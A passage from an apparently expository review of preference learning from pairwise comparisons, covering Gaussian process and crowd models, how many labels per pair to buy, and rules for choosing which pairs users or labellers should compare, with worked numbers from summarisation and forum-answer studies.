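Without text features, a Bradley–Terry or Crowd-BT model learns about a candidate only through comparisons that link it to others. Gaussian process preference learning also uses text features, assuming before it sees any labels that candidates with similar features probably have similar utilities. If a labeller prefers one answer about water freezing out of weak drinks, the model also raises its estimate for another answer that makes the same point.

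The model gives each utility a mean estimate, $\hat u$, and a measure of uncertainty. Simpson and Gurevych (2019), in *Scalable Bayesian Preference Learning for Crowds*, calculate the chance that a person prefers $a$ to $b$ as

$$P(a \succ b) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\hat u_a-\hat u_b}{\sqrt{1+C_{aa}+C_{bb}-2C_{ab}}}\right)$$

$C_{aa}$ and $C_{bb}$ are the variances of the two estimates, and $C_{ab}$ is their covariance, which is high when both estimates are likely to be wrong in the same direction. Suppose the estimated gap is 1. If both utilities were known exactly, the predicted preference for $a$ would be 84%. If each estimate had a variance of 1 and the errors were unrelated, it would be 72%. With a covariance of 0.9 it would be 82%, because most of the uncertainty affects both candidates equally and cancels. The same uncertainty estimates can help a system choose which pair to have labelled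 next.

The crowd version, crowdGPPL, also allows people to want different things. It gives candidate $a$ the following utility for person $j$:

$$u_{a,j} = t_a + \sum_{c} v_{c,a}\,w_{c,j}$$

The consensus utility $t_a$ is the same for everyone. Each component $c$ captures a difference in taste, where $v_{c,a}$ is how much of some quality the candidate has and $w_{c,j}$ is how much person $j$ likes or dislikes it. The model learns the components from the labels and shrinks unnecessary components towards zero.

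For example, a long summary might have a consensus utility of 1.0 and a short one 0.6. Suppose the only component is detail, with $v=1$ for the long summary and $v=-1$ for the short one.

| Person | Weight on detail, $w$ | Long summary | Short summary | Chance of choosing the long one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likes detail | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.1 | 92% |
| Likes brevity | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 27% |
| Consensus | 0 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 66% |

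These probabilities ignore uncertainty in the utilities. If most labellers liked detail, Crowd-BT would tend to treat the person who likes brevity as unreliable and give their labels less weight on every pair, including those where the issue was accuracy. CrowdGPPL can keep those labels and correct for the preference for brevity. This correction matters most when only a few people have judged a candidate, because their tastes could otherwise distort its consensus score.

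Doubling the number of candidates makes an exact Gaussian process take about eight times as long to compute. Simpson and Gurevych avoided this by summarising the candidates with a fixed number of representative points and updating the model from small random batches of labels. This let them train on about 16,400 labels from about 1,400 people, who judged how convincing about 1,050 short arguments were. They report that modelling personal preferences together with the consensus predicted both better than modelling each alone. Each person gave only about 11 labels, so the model had to infer much of their taste from other people who had made similar choices.

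### How much a majority of three improves the labels

Stiennon and colleagues had several labels for some of their pairs. On these pairs, a single labeller agreed with the researchers 72% of the time, and the majority of three labellers did so 77% of the time. This five-point gain is a larger share of the possible improvement than it looks, because the researchers made mistakes too and even perfect labels would not have agreed with them every time.

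A simple model shows how large the improvement may have been. Assume that every pair has a better summary and that each researcher finds it with probability $p$. Two researchers agree when both are right or both are wrong. They agreed with each other 73% of the time, so

$$p^2+(1-p)^2 = 0.73 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx 0.84$$

If a labeller is right with probability $q$, the 72% agreement with researchers gives

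$$pq+(1-p)(1-q) = 0.72 \quad\Rightarrow\quad q \approx 0.82$$

A majority vote of three labels is correct when at least two are, which happens with probability $q^3+3q^2(1-q)$, or about 92%. The next table extends the calculation.

| Labels per pair | Majority picks the better summary | Majority agrees with one researcher |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82% | 72% |
| 3 | 92% | 78% |
| 5 | 96% | 81% |
| Perfect labels | 100% | 84% |

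The predicted 78% is close to the observed 77%. On these assumptions, three labels removed more than half of the errors. The model also predicts that two labellers will agree 71% of the time, and the observed rate was 72%.

The estimate depends on several assumptions. The 73% and 72% come from different sets of pairs, since the researchers measured their own agreement on summaries by one imitation model. The 73% also has a standard error of 4 points. Replacing it with 69% or 77% changes the prediction for three labellers only slightly, to 77% or 79%, so the close match is weak evidence of how accurate the researchers were.

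The calculation also assumes that all pairs are equally hard and that labellers make mistakes independently. If everyone instead picked the better summary on 44% of pairs and guessed on the rest, two people would still agree 72% of the time, but a majority of three would agree with a researcher no more often than one labeller did. The observed rise to 77% suggests that many errors were individual slips that other labellers' votes could correct. If errors partly overlap, though, a majority's true accuracy is below 92%.

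### New pairs or repeated labels for training

Stiennon and colleagues mostly bought one label per pair, and the amount of information in the labels supports that choice. If a labeller is right 82% of the time, one label provides 0.33 bits about which summary is better. Three labels on different pairs provide 0.99 bits in total. Three labels on the same pair provide 0.66 bits if the researchers keep the vote count, and 0.59 if they keep only the majority verdict, which does not distinguish 3–0 from 2–1.

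Collecting three labels per pair can be better value than collecting one if pairs are expensive to prepare. If a label costs $l$ and a new pair costs $c$ to prepare, single labels cost $(c+l)/0.33$ per bit and sets of three cost $(c+3l)/0.66$. The two are equal when $c$ is about the same as $l$. A language model can write two short summaries for much less than the $0.67 assumed earlier for a label, so single labels are better value for summaries like these. For long research reports that people have to screen first, preparing a pair could cost more than a label, so repeated labels may be better value.

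Victor Sheng, Foster Provost and Panagiotis Ipeirotis similarly found in *Get Another Label?* (2008) that repeated labelling could improve a classification model but did not always do so. Its advantage grew when new examples cost money to prepare. Choosing which examples to label again generally worked better than labelling everything the same number of times.

In *Learning From Noisy Singly-Labeled Data* (2017), Ashish Khetan, Zachary Lipton and Anima Anandkumar showed theoretically that labelling many examples once is better than labelling fewer examples several times when workers' accuracy exceeds a threshold. They also estimated each worker's reliability from only one label per example, by comparing the worker's answers with the current model's predictions. A project can therefore correct for unreliable workers without buying every label twice. But a worker who notices something the model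 keeps missing may look unreliable.

However, adding pairs improves accuracy only slowly. When Stiennon and colleagues trained reward models on between 8,000 and 64,000 comparisons, each doubling of the data raised accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, while doubling the size of the model added about 1.8 points. They did not compare this with spending the same money on three labels per pair, which would have bought a third as many pairs. At 1.1 points per doubling, having fewer pairs would lower accuracy by about 1.7 points, and the cleaner labels would have to raise it by that much to compensate.

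Random errors in single labels do limited harm to training because many of them cancel. If 90% of careful readers prefer $a$ and 18% of labels are then switched at random, about 76% of the recorded labels still favour $a$. The preference looks weaker but has the same direction, so a model with enough similar pairs can still learn the right order. This may be why adding low-confidence labels improved the reward model of Stiennon and colleagues. Systematic errors don't cancel. If most labellers miss the same unsupported claim, buying more of their labels will only make the model more confident in the mistake.

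### Training on pairs with different levels of agreement

Cleaning the data by removing pairs on which labellers disagree also removes the closest comparisons. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023) tested this on the Reddit comparisons. On one pair, 22 labellers split 11 to 11 over two summaries of a question about where to go on a road trip. On another, all 22 preferred the summary that made clear that a woman's boyfriend still lived with the wife he was separated from.

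Gooding and Mansoor made four training sets of 2,000 pairs that had more than one label. One set had the highest agreement between labels, one had the lowest, one had a range of agreement levels similar to that in the full data, and one was a random sample. They trained a 13-billion-parameter reward model on each set and tested it on 1,267 other pairs. The model trained on a range of agreement levels was the most accurate, the random-sample model was close behind, and the low-agreement model was clearly the worst.

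They then compared the reward models' scores with expert ratings of news summaries. The table shows the rank correlations for the most accurate version of each model.

| Training pairs | Coherence | Factual consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Range of agreement | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
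| Random sample | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |

The mixed set did best on coherence and relevance but much worse than the high-agreement set on factual consistency. This is possibly because labellers tend to agree when one summary contains an obvious error, so high-agreement pairs include more examples of errors. Closer pairs may give more information about which details to include. The overall accuracy figure doesn't show the mixed set's weakness on factual consistency, which is important for a summariser that must not invent facts.

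Gooding and Mansoor also used the reward models to train a small summariser. The mixed set gave the highest ROUGE scores, but this is weak support because ROUGE matches people's preferences poorly. The random sample did nearly as well as the mixed one in the accuracy test and had no such weakness on factual consistency. The results therefore give little reason to buy several labels per pair just to control the mix of agreement levels, though they do suggest not filling a training set with pairs on which people split evenly.

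### Repeated labels in test data

Label errors in a test set lower every model's measured accuracy and make differences between models harder to detect. Suppose one preference model picks the better candidate in 80% of pairs and another in 75%. Tested against single labels that are right 82% of the time, they would score about 69% and 66%, so the gap shrinks from 5 points to 3. Tested against the majority of three such labels per pair, the gap would be about 4 points.

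Stiennon and colleagues trained on low-confidence labels but removed them from the validation set they used to choose between reward models. A test set with only confident labels is less noisy but also easier, so it can't be used to measure how well a model judges close pairs.

Even in a test set, repeated labels may not be the best use of the budget. With 3,000 labels, researchers could compare the two models above on 3,000 pairs with one label each or on 1,000 pairs with three labels each. Repeating labels increases the measured gap between the models, but the smaller sample increases the margin of error by more. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found the same pattern in human evaluations of translation systems, where one rating per document gave more stable system rankings than two ratings on half as many documents. The researchers had only three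 ratings per item, so they could not test much larger numbers.

By contrast, *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found, using seven datasets and simulated answers, that collecting as many as 100 responses per item could make comparisons of two models more reproducible than spreading the same budget over more items. *Forest vs Tree* (2025), by Deepak Pandita and colleagues, partly explains this by showing that the best balance between items and raters depended on the measure, and that measures that use the full range of people's answers gained more from extra raters. Researchers who want to know which system wins more often mostly need more items, while those testing whether a model can predict that 60% of readers will prefer one summary need enough readers per pair to measure that percentage.

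Reusing raters also means that labels are not independent, for example when one person judges 200 pairs and always favours long texts. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) compared tests that track each rater across items with tests that treat every answer as if it came from a new person. Tracking raters produced weaker evidence from the same data, so researchers needed larger budgets to reach a firm conclusion. For one measure, the best number of raters per item rose from 40 to 100 on DICES, a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, and from 9 to 20 on a dataset of toxic comments. People probably disagree more about safety and toxicity than about summaries, so these numbers may not carry over, but tests that ignore who gave each label can still make a result look more certain than it is.

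### Telling errors from real disagreement

More labels can correct careless mistakes, but they cannot settle a difference in taste. Suppose that 60% of careful readers prefer a detailed summary and 40% a brief one. A majority vote among three of them would pick the detailed summary 65% of the time, and a vote among 101 would pick it 98% of the time. The verdict becomes more consistent, although readers are as divided as before. Training a model on the majority verdict would teach it that the detailed summary is the right answer, while training it on the vote share would teach it the 60/40 split.

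Asking the same people to judge the same pairs again helps to separate momentary slips from lasting differences between labellers. If labellers repeat their own choices 90% of the time but agree with each other only 70% of the time, most of the disagreement must come from lasting differences, such as different tastes or different readings of the instructions. Clearer instructions or discussion might remove the differences in reading. If labellers still disagree after that, a crowd model such as crowdGPPL fits the data better than one that treats every minority choice as an error.

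### How many pairs a ranking needs

Researchers ranking a fixed set of candidates can choose how many pairs to label and how many people judge each pair. Fifty candidates form 1,225 pairs. Connecting all the candidates through comparisons takes at least 49 of them. Sorting the candidates takes at least 214 comparisons if every answer is correct, because there are about $2^{214}$ possible orders and each answer can at best halve the number that remain. Noisy labels raise that minimum.

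Zhao and colleagues chose 612 pairs for each category of 50 paintings, about half of all possible pairs. Any two paintings were either compared directly or both compared with some third painting, so errors could not build up along long chains of comparisons. Five experts judged every chosen pair on five qualities, such as composition and brush technique. This took about 108 hours of expert time, and labelling the remaining pairs would have roughly doubled that.

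To check whether half the pairs were enough, the researchers used judgements by Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that processes images and text, instead of asking experts to label all 1,225 pairs. Rankings based on 612 of the model's judgements had an average correlation of 0.986 with rankings based on all of them. The correlation levelled off well before 612 pairs, so fewer might have been enough.

This is only indirect evidence about people. The model's ranking of the paintings correlated at just 0.64 with the experts' combined scores, and its errors may follow a different pattern from theirs. The 612 judgements were also part of the full set, which makes the two rankings more alike than rankings from two independent sets of labels would be.

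The number of experts had a clearer effect. A ranking from one expert's comparisons had an average correlation of 0.86 with the ranking from all five, and a ranking from three experts had a correlation of 0.95. These figures are also somewhat inflated, because the ranking from all five includes the same experts' comparisons. They still suggest that once half of all pairs have labels, another person's judgement of the same pairs can improve a ranking more than labelling the remaining pairs would. A reward model for summaries differs because it has to score posts and summaries it has never seen, and the supply of new pairs is practically unlimited.

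## Which pairs should a user compare to find the best answer or summary quickly?

A user who will make only about ten comparisons should compare the current favourite with candidates that might beat it by a worthwhile margin. In simulations, this rule ranked the accepted answer to a forum question first far more often than rules that chose the pairs with the most uncertain scores. There is much less evidence from real users, and it comes from an earlier system that chose pairs differently.

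A pool of 100 forum answers contains 4,950 pairs. In *Preference-based Interactive Multi-Document Summarisation*, Gao, Meyer and Gurevych (2019) found that people took 43 seconds on average to choose between two short news summaries. At that speed, judging every pair would take 59 hours. A knockout contest, in which the loser of each comparison drops out, would take 99 comparisons, or 71 minutes. Ten comparisons would take about seven minutes. To work with only ten, a system needs reasonable starting scores for all the candidates and must use each label to revise the scores of candidates the user has not seen.

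An interactive system chooses each pair using an acquisition function, a formula for how useful a label on a given pair would be. The user picks one of the two candidates, and the system retrains its preference model on all the labels so far before choosing the next pair. The labels serve one person with one question or topic, so the model doesn't have to learn what people in general prefer.

### Marking phrases or comparing summaries

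An early system of this kind, described in *Joint Optimization of User-desired Content in Multi-document Summaries* (P.V.S and Meyer, 2017), asked users to mark phrases instead of comparing summaries. It showed the user a draft summary made of sentences from several articles, and the user marked the important two-word phrases. The system gave marked phrases the maximum weight and the draft's other phrases a weight of zero. An optimiser then built the next draft from the sentences that covered the most weight within the length limit.

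Users can only mark phrases that appear in a draft, so later versions of the system favoured sentences with phrases the user had not yet seen. One version used uncertainty sampling, which gave extra weight to the phrases that a classifier trained on the user's earlier answers was least able to label as important or unimportant.

P.V.S and Meyer allowed ten rounds of feedback because they thought users would not accept more. They tested the system with a simulated user, a program that marked a phrase whenever it appeared in a human-written reference summary. The table gives the ROUGE-2 scores, which are based on the two-word phrases a summary shares with the reference, for a German educational dataset and for news articles from the 2004 Document Understanding Conference (DUC).

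| System | German educational texts | DUC 2004 news |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 0.183 | 0.090 |
| Simple marking | 0.654 | 0.176 |
| Marking with uncertainty sampling | 0.729 | 0.178 |
| Best possible extract | 0.750 | 0.212 |

On the news articles, almost all of the improvement came from having any feedback, rather than from choosing which phrases to ask about. The simulated user also never made a mistake, and its answers revealed the reference summary phrase by phrase.

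In the 2019 study by Gao and colleagues, 12 people took 102 seconds on average to mark the phrases in one summary, more than twice as long as they needed to compare two summaries. They also rated comparison as easier to use, at 3.8 out of 5 against 2.4 for marking phrases. But they marked about seven phrases per summary, while a comparison gives at most one bit of information. Comparisons therefore save time only if the system can learn from a small number of them.

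### Learning a score before writing the summary

Earlier systems needed far too many comparisons to learn from. One method, structured prediction from partial information (SPPI), shows the user two outputs, adjusts its weights slightly after the user chooses one, and then discards the label. *APRIL* (Gao, Meyer and Gurevych, 2018) reports that SPPI needed at least hundreds of thousands of rounds to produce near-optimal results on tasks such as translation, even with simulated users who never made mistakes. At 43 seconds each, 100,000 comparisons would take about 1,200 hours.

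They blamed SPPI's tendency to show pairs with a large estimated gap in quality. Such pairs quickly separate good outputs from bad ones, but finding the best of the good ones takes a long time. They also blamed SPPI's use of each label for only one small update.

APRIL splits the work into two stages. In the first, the user compares pairs of summaries, and a Bradley–Terry model fitted to all the labels ranks a large pool of candidates. In the second, a reinforcement-learning program builds summaries sentence by sentence. Its reward for each finished summary is the share of candidates that summary would outrank. The program can write 5,000 practice summaries without user input, so the number of comparisons falls to between 10 and 100.

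With an error-free simulated user on DUC 2004, APRIL reached a ROUGE-2 score of 0.116 after 10 comparisons and 0.118 after 100, while SPPI reached 0.106 after 100. The figures of about 100,000 comparisons and about 100 cannot be compared directly, because the larger one is for near-optimal results on other tasks. APRIL's 0.118 is well below the 0.184 that the same summariser reached when its rewards came directly from the reference summaries.

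Gao and colleagues also compared ways of choosing the pairs in the first stage. They measured how well the learned ranking of 10,000 summaries correlated with a ranking by ROUGE. Without any comparisons, the correlation was 0.30.

| Simulated user, 100 comparisons | Random pairs | Uncertainty sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Never errs | 0.38 | 0.59 |
| Most errors on close pairs | 0.31 | 0.33 |

Uncertainty sampling was much better with a perfect user but had almost no advantage with the noisiest one. The measure also depends on how well the whole pool is ordered, including thousands of poor summaries that nobody would want to read.

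### Why uncertainty sampling wastes labels

In APRIL, uncertainty sampling gives each candidate $a$ the score

$$\text{uncertainty}(a) = \min(p_a,\,1-p_a), \qquad p_a=\sigma(u_a)$$

where $p_a$ stands for the probability that $a$ is a good candidate. The system then shows the two candidates with the highest scores. A candidate with utility 0 scores 0.5, the maximum, while one with utility 2 scores only 0.12.

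Simpson and colleagues point out that this formula cannot distinguish a candidate the user has never judged from a mediocre one. If a user has compared a middling answer with 20 others, its estimated utility may be accurate and still close to 0. Its uncertainty score stays at 0.5, so the system may keep asking about it. The system asks less often about a seemingly excellent answer with an estimated utility of 2, although the user would benefit more from knowing whether that answer really is excellent.

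The formula mixes two kinds of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty can be reduced by collecting more labels. Aleatoric uncertainty remains however many labels there are, because people choose almost at random between candidates of similar quality. A standard Bradley–Terry fit estimates each candidate's utility as a single number and doesn't record how much evidence supports it. Simpson and colleagues replaced it with Gaussian process preference learning, which gives each utility a mean and a variance.

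Variances help only if the acquisition function uses them well. One simple rule picks the pair whose predicted result is closest to 50–50. This rule can also waste labels, because the prediction for two answers with the same utility is still 50–50 after the user has judged both many times.

Expected information gain avoids that mistake. For a pair $a$ and $b$ it is

$$I(a,b)=H\big(P(a\succ b)\big)-\mathbb{E}\big[H\big(\Phi(u_a-u_b)\big)\big]$$

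where $H$ is entropy, the unpredictability of an answer in bits. It is 1 for a 50–50 choice and 0 for a certain one. The first term is how unpredictable the user's choice is now. The second is how unpredictable it would be, on average, if the exact utilities were known. The difference is the amount that the label is expected to reveal about the utilities. For two well-known answers of equal quality, both terms are close to 1 and the gain is close to 0.

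Choosing the pair with the highest information gain suits a system that needs accurate scores for every candidate. But that pair can be two bad answers, and someone looking for one good answer doesn't need to know which of them is worse.

### Expected improvement

Simpson and colleagues turned to Bayesian optimisation, a family of methods for finding the highest point of an unknown function with few measurements. Their main rule compares the current best candidate, $b$, with the rival that has the highest expected improvement over it. If a rival $a$ turns out to be better, the improvement is the difference in utility. If it turns out to be worse, the improvement is zero because the user can keep $b$. The average over all the possibilities is

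$$\text{EI}(a)=\sqrt{v}\,\big[z\,\Phi(z)+\phi(z)\big],\qquad z=\frac{\hat u_a-\hat u_b}{\sqrt v},\qquad v=C_{aa}+C_{bb}-2C_{ab}$$

Here $\hat u$ is an estimated utility, $v$ is the variance of the difference between the two utilities, and $\phi$ is the height of the standard bell curve.

Suppose the current best answer has an estimated utility of 1.0 and there are two possible rivals.

| | Rival 1 | Rival 2 |
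|---|---|---|
| Estimated utility | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Variance of the difference, $v$ | 0.5 | 0.02 |
| $z$ | −0.57 | −0.71 |
| Chance of being better than the current best, $\Phi(z)$ | 29% | 24% |
| Average lead if it is better | 0.44 | 0.08 |
| Expected improvement | 0.126 | 0.020 |

The system shows the user rival 1, even though rival 2 has the higher estimate. The two are about equally likely to be better than the current best, but rival 2 could only be slightly better.

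A single label would also affect rivals 1 and 2 very differently. If the user prefers rival 1 to the current best, the estimated gap of 0.40 disappears and rival 1 moves just ahead. If the user prefers rival 2, the gap narrows only from 0.10 to 0.08, so the current best stays on top.

The next table adds two poor answers, each with an estimated utility of −1.0, to show where the rules differ. The assumed variance of the difference in utility is 0.5, both between the two poor answers and between each of them and the current best.

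| Pair | Predicted choice | Information gain | Expected improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current best and rival 1 | 63–37 | 0.17 bits | 0.126 |
| Current best and rival 2 | 54–46 | 0.01 bits | 0.020 |
| Two poor answers | 50–50 | 0.17 bits | 0.0005 for either |

A rule that selects the pair with the predicted preference closest to even would choose the two poor answers. Information gain gives that pair about as high a score as the comparison with rival 1. Only expected improvement gives it almost no value.

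Expected improvement may also never show the user the best answer if the model gives that answer a low score with a small variance. Thompson sampling reduces this risk by drawing one random set of utilities from the model's current estimates and choosing the candidate with the highest utility. In a pool of only the current best and rival 1, rival 1 would have the higher utility in 29% of draws. Simpson and colleagues then paired the chosen candidate with the partner that gave the highest information gain. Candidates with high estimates are still chosen most often, but the labels are spread more widely than under expected improvement.

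### Ten comparisons per forum question

Simpson and colleagues tested these rules on their pools of 100 Stack Exchange answers. The starting scores came from COALA, a model trained on other questions from the same forum. A simulated user then made ten comparisons per question. The table shows how often the top-ranked answer was the one the asker had accepted.

| Method | Apple | Cooking | Travel |
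|---|---|---|---|
| COALA, no comparisons | 31.8% | 47.8% | 53.3% |
| Bradley–Terry, uncertainty sampling | 23.3% | 30.8% | 34.7% |
| Gaussian process, random pairs | 35.2% | 48.9% | 55.6% |
| Gaussian process, closest prediction | 29.0% | 39.2% | 47.6% |
| Gaussian process, information gain | 30.2% | 37.2% | 46.9% |
| Gaussian process, Thompson sampling | 27.4% | 35.3% | 41.4% |
| Gaussian process, expected improvement | 61.5% | 75.0% | 78.4% |

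For the question of whether freezing ruins whisky, COALA's top answer before any comparisons was about chilling a drink without diluting it. After ten comparisons chosen by expected improvement, the top answer explained that the freezer should not harm strong spirits.

Every other active rule left the user with a worse top answer, on average, than making no comparisons. Simpson and colleagues explain that the uncertainty-based rules began by comparing many poor answers. When one poor answer beats another, its score goes up, and it can overtake a good answer that COALA had ranked above it. The simulated users' errors are unlikely to be the main cause, because expected improvement gained so much from the same users' comparisons. The uncertainty-based rules recovered once they moved on to stronger candidates, but a user who stops after ten comparisons would not benefit.

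### The part played by the starting scores

The large gain from expected improvement depended on using COALA's scores from the start. A Gaussian process needs a prior, an estimate of each utility before any labels arrive. Simpson and colleagues set the prior means to COALA's scores, so the first comparison included an answer with a good chance of being the best. They also tried starting the Gaussian process without these scores and averaging its predictions with COALA's after the ten comparisons.

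| Expected improvement, ten comparisons | Apple | Cooking | Travel |
|---|---|---|---|
| COALA's scores averaged in afterwards | 37.3% | 46.9% | 46.6% |
| COALA's scores used from the start | 61.5% | 75.0% | 78.4% |

Without the early guidance, expected improvement was slightly worse than COALA alone on Cooking and clearly worse on Travel. When a model starts with no information, its current best answer is arbitrary, and ten comparisons are too few to search 100 answers. But good starting scores were not enough to make the other rules work well. On Cooking, the rule that picks the closest prediction did worse with COALA's scores from the start (39.2%) than when the researchers added them later (45.1%).

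A stronger starting model made little difference to the final result. Simpson and colleagues repeated the experiment with BERT-cQA, a neural network whose initial accuracy on Apple was 40.1%, compared with COALA's 31.8%. After ten comparisons chosen by expected improvement, the two versions reached 61.4% and 61.5%. BERT-cQA described each answer with 768 numbers instead of 50, and ten labels provide very little information about so many features. When information gain was used to choose the pairs, accuracy fell to 8.0% on Apple, 14.0% on Cooking and 9.5% on Travel.

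The method gives every starting score the same confidence. If COALA is reliable on questions about recipes but poor on questions about kitchen equipment, the Gaussian process does not explore more widely on the equipment questions. Simpson and colleagues leave this problem for future work.

### Twenty comparisons per news topic

For summarisation, Simpson and colleagues gave the simulated user 20 comparisons among each topic's 10,000 candidates. They used NDCG@1% to measure the quality of the top 1% of the ranking, which is 100 summaries. NDCG stands for normalised discounted cumulative gain. In its common form, with $g_i$ as the true score of the summary in position $i$, the calculation starts with

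$$\text{DCG}=\sum_{i=1}^{100}\frac{g_i}{\log_2(i+1)}$$

and divides the result by the value for a perfect ranking. A score of 1 therefore means that the best 100 summaries are in the right order. The summary in first place counts about 6.7 times as much as the one in 100th place, and summaries below that do not count at all.

The second measure, Pearson correlation, covers all 10,000 candidates. The figures below are averages over three DUC collections, and the starting scores come from REAPER, a set of hand-written rules for judging summaries.

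| Method, 20 comparisons | NDCG@1% | Correlation over all candidates |
|---|---|---|
| REAPER, no comparisons | 0.57 | 0.29 |
| Bradley–Terry, random pairs | 0.63 | 0.37 |
| Bradley–Terry, uncertainty sampling | 0.64 | 0.37 |
| Gaussian process, information gain | 0.66 | 0.37 |
| Gaussian process, Thompson sampling | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| Gaussian process, expected improvement | 0.68 | 0.34 |

Expected improvement ranked the top summaries best but had the lowest correlation of the interactive methods shown, because it concentrated its labels near the top and gathered little information about the rest. Its lead was far smaller than in the forum experiment because many of the 10,000 candidate summaries resemble one another, which makes the best one harder to pick out than one correct answer among 100.

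A low correlation may not matter even when the scores are used to train a summariser. Simpson and colleagues tested this by giving a reinforcement-learning program the candidates' true scores, but replacing the lowest ones with a single low value. The program's summaries improved as the researchers gave this value to more candidates, until about 90% of them shared it. Training required identifying the bad summaries, but not ranking them against each other.

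They then trained the program on scores learned from 20 comparisons, this time starting from SUPERT, a stronger automatic scorer. On DUC 2004, the summaries had a ROUGE-2 score of 0.086 without any comparisons. The score rose to 0.101 with uncertainty sampling, 0.106 with information gain and 0.122 with expected improvement. The methods ranked in the same order on the 2001 and 2002 collections. The results varied very little when they repeated the training with different random seeds, so random variation in the reinforcement learning does not explain the differences.

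### Fewer comparisons with a neural ranker

The Gaussian process works with a fixed description of each text, which limits what it can learn. In *Efficiently Acquiring Human Feedback with Bayesian Deep Learning*, Fang, Gor and Simpson instead adjusted a whole neural network after each round of labels. An ordinary network gives one score per candidate and no variance, so they tried two ways of estimating uncertainty. Monte Carlo dropout scores each candidate 20 times, with random parts of the network switched off each time, and uses the spread of the scores. SWAG gets a similar spread from versions of the network saved at different points in training.

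The network first learned from other questions in the same forums, then from four simulated comparisons on each new question. The table shows average accuracy across the three forums.

| Model | Rule | Accuracy after four comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | Expected improvement | 58.0% |
| Neural network | Uncertainty sampling | 59.6% |
| Neural network with SWAG | Expected improvement | 64.8% |
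| Neural network with Monte Carlo dropout | Expected improvement | 73.3% |

In the 2020 experiments, the Gaussian process averaged 71.6% after ten comparisons, and the best network did about as well after four. For news summaries, the network with dropout reached an NDCG@1% of 0.660 after six comparisons, while the Gaussian process reached 0.636 after 20. The network reached only 0.551 with uncertainty sampling, so the rule for choosing pairs still mattered even with a better network. The choice of uncertainty estimate also mattered, since dropout beat SWAG by more than eight points on forum questions.

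### How realistic the simulated users were

All the comparisons in these experiments with Gaussian processes and neural rankers came from simulated users. In the 2020 study, each candidate had a gold score $g$, based on its ROUGE match with the accepted answer or with a reference summary. The simulated user preferred $a$ to $b$ with probability

$$P(a\succ b)=\sigma\!\left(\frac{g_a-g_b}{t}\right)$$

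where a larger $t$ means more mistakes. Simpson and colleagues set $t$ so that the choices matched the gold scores 83% of the time for forum answers and 66% of the time for summaries.

The 66% reflects how often people agreed with ROUGE in the 2019 study by Gao and colleagues. Twelve people compared pairs of summaries with different gaps between their ROUGE-based quality scores, which ran from 0 to 10. In one pair about Clarence Thomas's confirmation hearings, the gap was about 1, and 7 of the 12 preferred the higher-scoring summary. In another pair, the gap was about 5, and all 12 preferred the higher-scoring summary; the other one included radio frequencies and television times for the hearings. A logistic curve fitted to everyone's choices predicts 62% agreement at a gap of 1 and 91% at a gap of 5.

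So the simulation has some support, at least for summaries made of randomly chosen sentences, which can differ greatly in quality. ROUGE is much less useful for telling apart two fluent summaries, so a simulated user based on it would be a poor model of a real user choosing between them.

In the forum experiment, the simulated user scored every candidate by its similarity to the accepted answer, which was itself in the pool. The accepted answer therefore got the highest possible score, which gave the simulated user one clear favourite. Real readers may find several answers equally useful, or prefer a newer one that the asker never saw. The rise to between 61% and 78% shows how quickly expected improvement can find an answer that a user clearly prefers, and real readers without such a clear preference would probably benefit less from the method.

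The summary experiment avoids this problem because experts wrote the references and no candidate copied them. But both the simulated preferences and the final scores came from ROUGE, so the results cannot show whether people would like the summaries more.

Simulated mistakes are also random, whereas real users can make the same mistake repeatedly, for example by always preferring the longer answer. An early mistake affects which pairs the system shows next. Simpson and colleagues acknowledge that errors could be systematic, but argue that a user may legitimately disagree with the gold text, since the ranking is meant to adapt to that person's needs.

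### Tests with real users

In 2018, Gao and colleagues used APRIL to generate summaries of three topics, with an error-free simulated user supplying the comparisons. They then showed these summaries to seven people next to summaries from SPPI, and all seven preferred APRIL's on every topic. This shows that people noticed the difference in quality, but not that their own comparisons would have produced it.

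In 2019 the researchers had seven people use the system. Each read two 200-word background texts on a topic and then compared ten pairs of summaries. After each comparison, the system kept one summary and paired it with a new one that was as different from it as possible. This rule had done well in simulations, probably because dissimilar summaries often differ clearly in quality, which makes them easier to compare. Keeping one summary also meant that each user read 11 summaries instead of 20.

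At the end, each person chose between a summary based on their comparisons and one made without any feedback.

| Topic | Preferred the summary based on their comparisons |
|---|---|
| Removal of Checkpoint Charlie in Berlin | 6 of 7 |
| Impeachment of President Clinton | 5 of 7 |
| John Lennon | 4 of 7 |

Overall, people preferred the summary based on their comparisons in 15 of 21 cases. If neither version were better and the 21 choices were independent, a split at least this uneven would happen about 8% of the time. The same seven people judged all three topics, so the evidence is weaker than that figure suggests. On the John Lennon topic, the summaries based on comparisons had lower ROUGE scores on average, but most people chose them. The simulated user predicted the opposite.

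After ten rounds of real feedback, people preferred APRIL's summaries to SPPI's 82% of the time on the Clinton topic and 75% on the Lennon topic, but only 50% on Checkpoint Charlie. Two other people had supplied the feedback for the SPPI summaries, so this test measured general quality more than how well a summary suited the person judging it. SPPI was also a weak baseline with so few labels. In simulations on the 2001 collection, its ROUGE-1 score was 0.323 both before and after ten rounds.

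Neither of these user tests included expected improvement, the rule with the best results in simulation. They also don't show whether the effort is worthwhile for the user, who reads eleven 100-word summaries, or 1,100 words, plus the background texts, to get one more 100-word summary. The articles on a typical DUC 2004 topic contain under 6,000 words, so the user reads about a fifth as much as the summary was supposed to save.

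## Which pairs should be labelled to train a general preference model?

No rule for choosing pairs has reliably beaten random selection when the aim is a preference model that can judge new posts and questions. A 2022 test on Reddit summaries showed no clear gain. Later tests on general chat requests have had conflicting results, and in most of them a model supplied the labels instead of people.

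A general preference model has to score texts that nobody has labelled, so a label is useful to the extent that it improves the model's predictions on other pairs. A user who only wants one good answer, by contrast, can ignore the order of the bad answers and stop after ten comparisons.

### What one label teaches about other pairs

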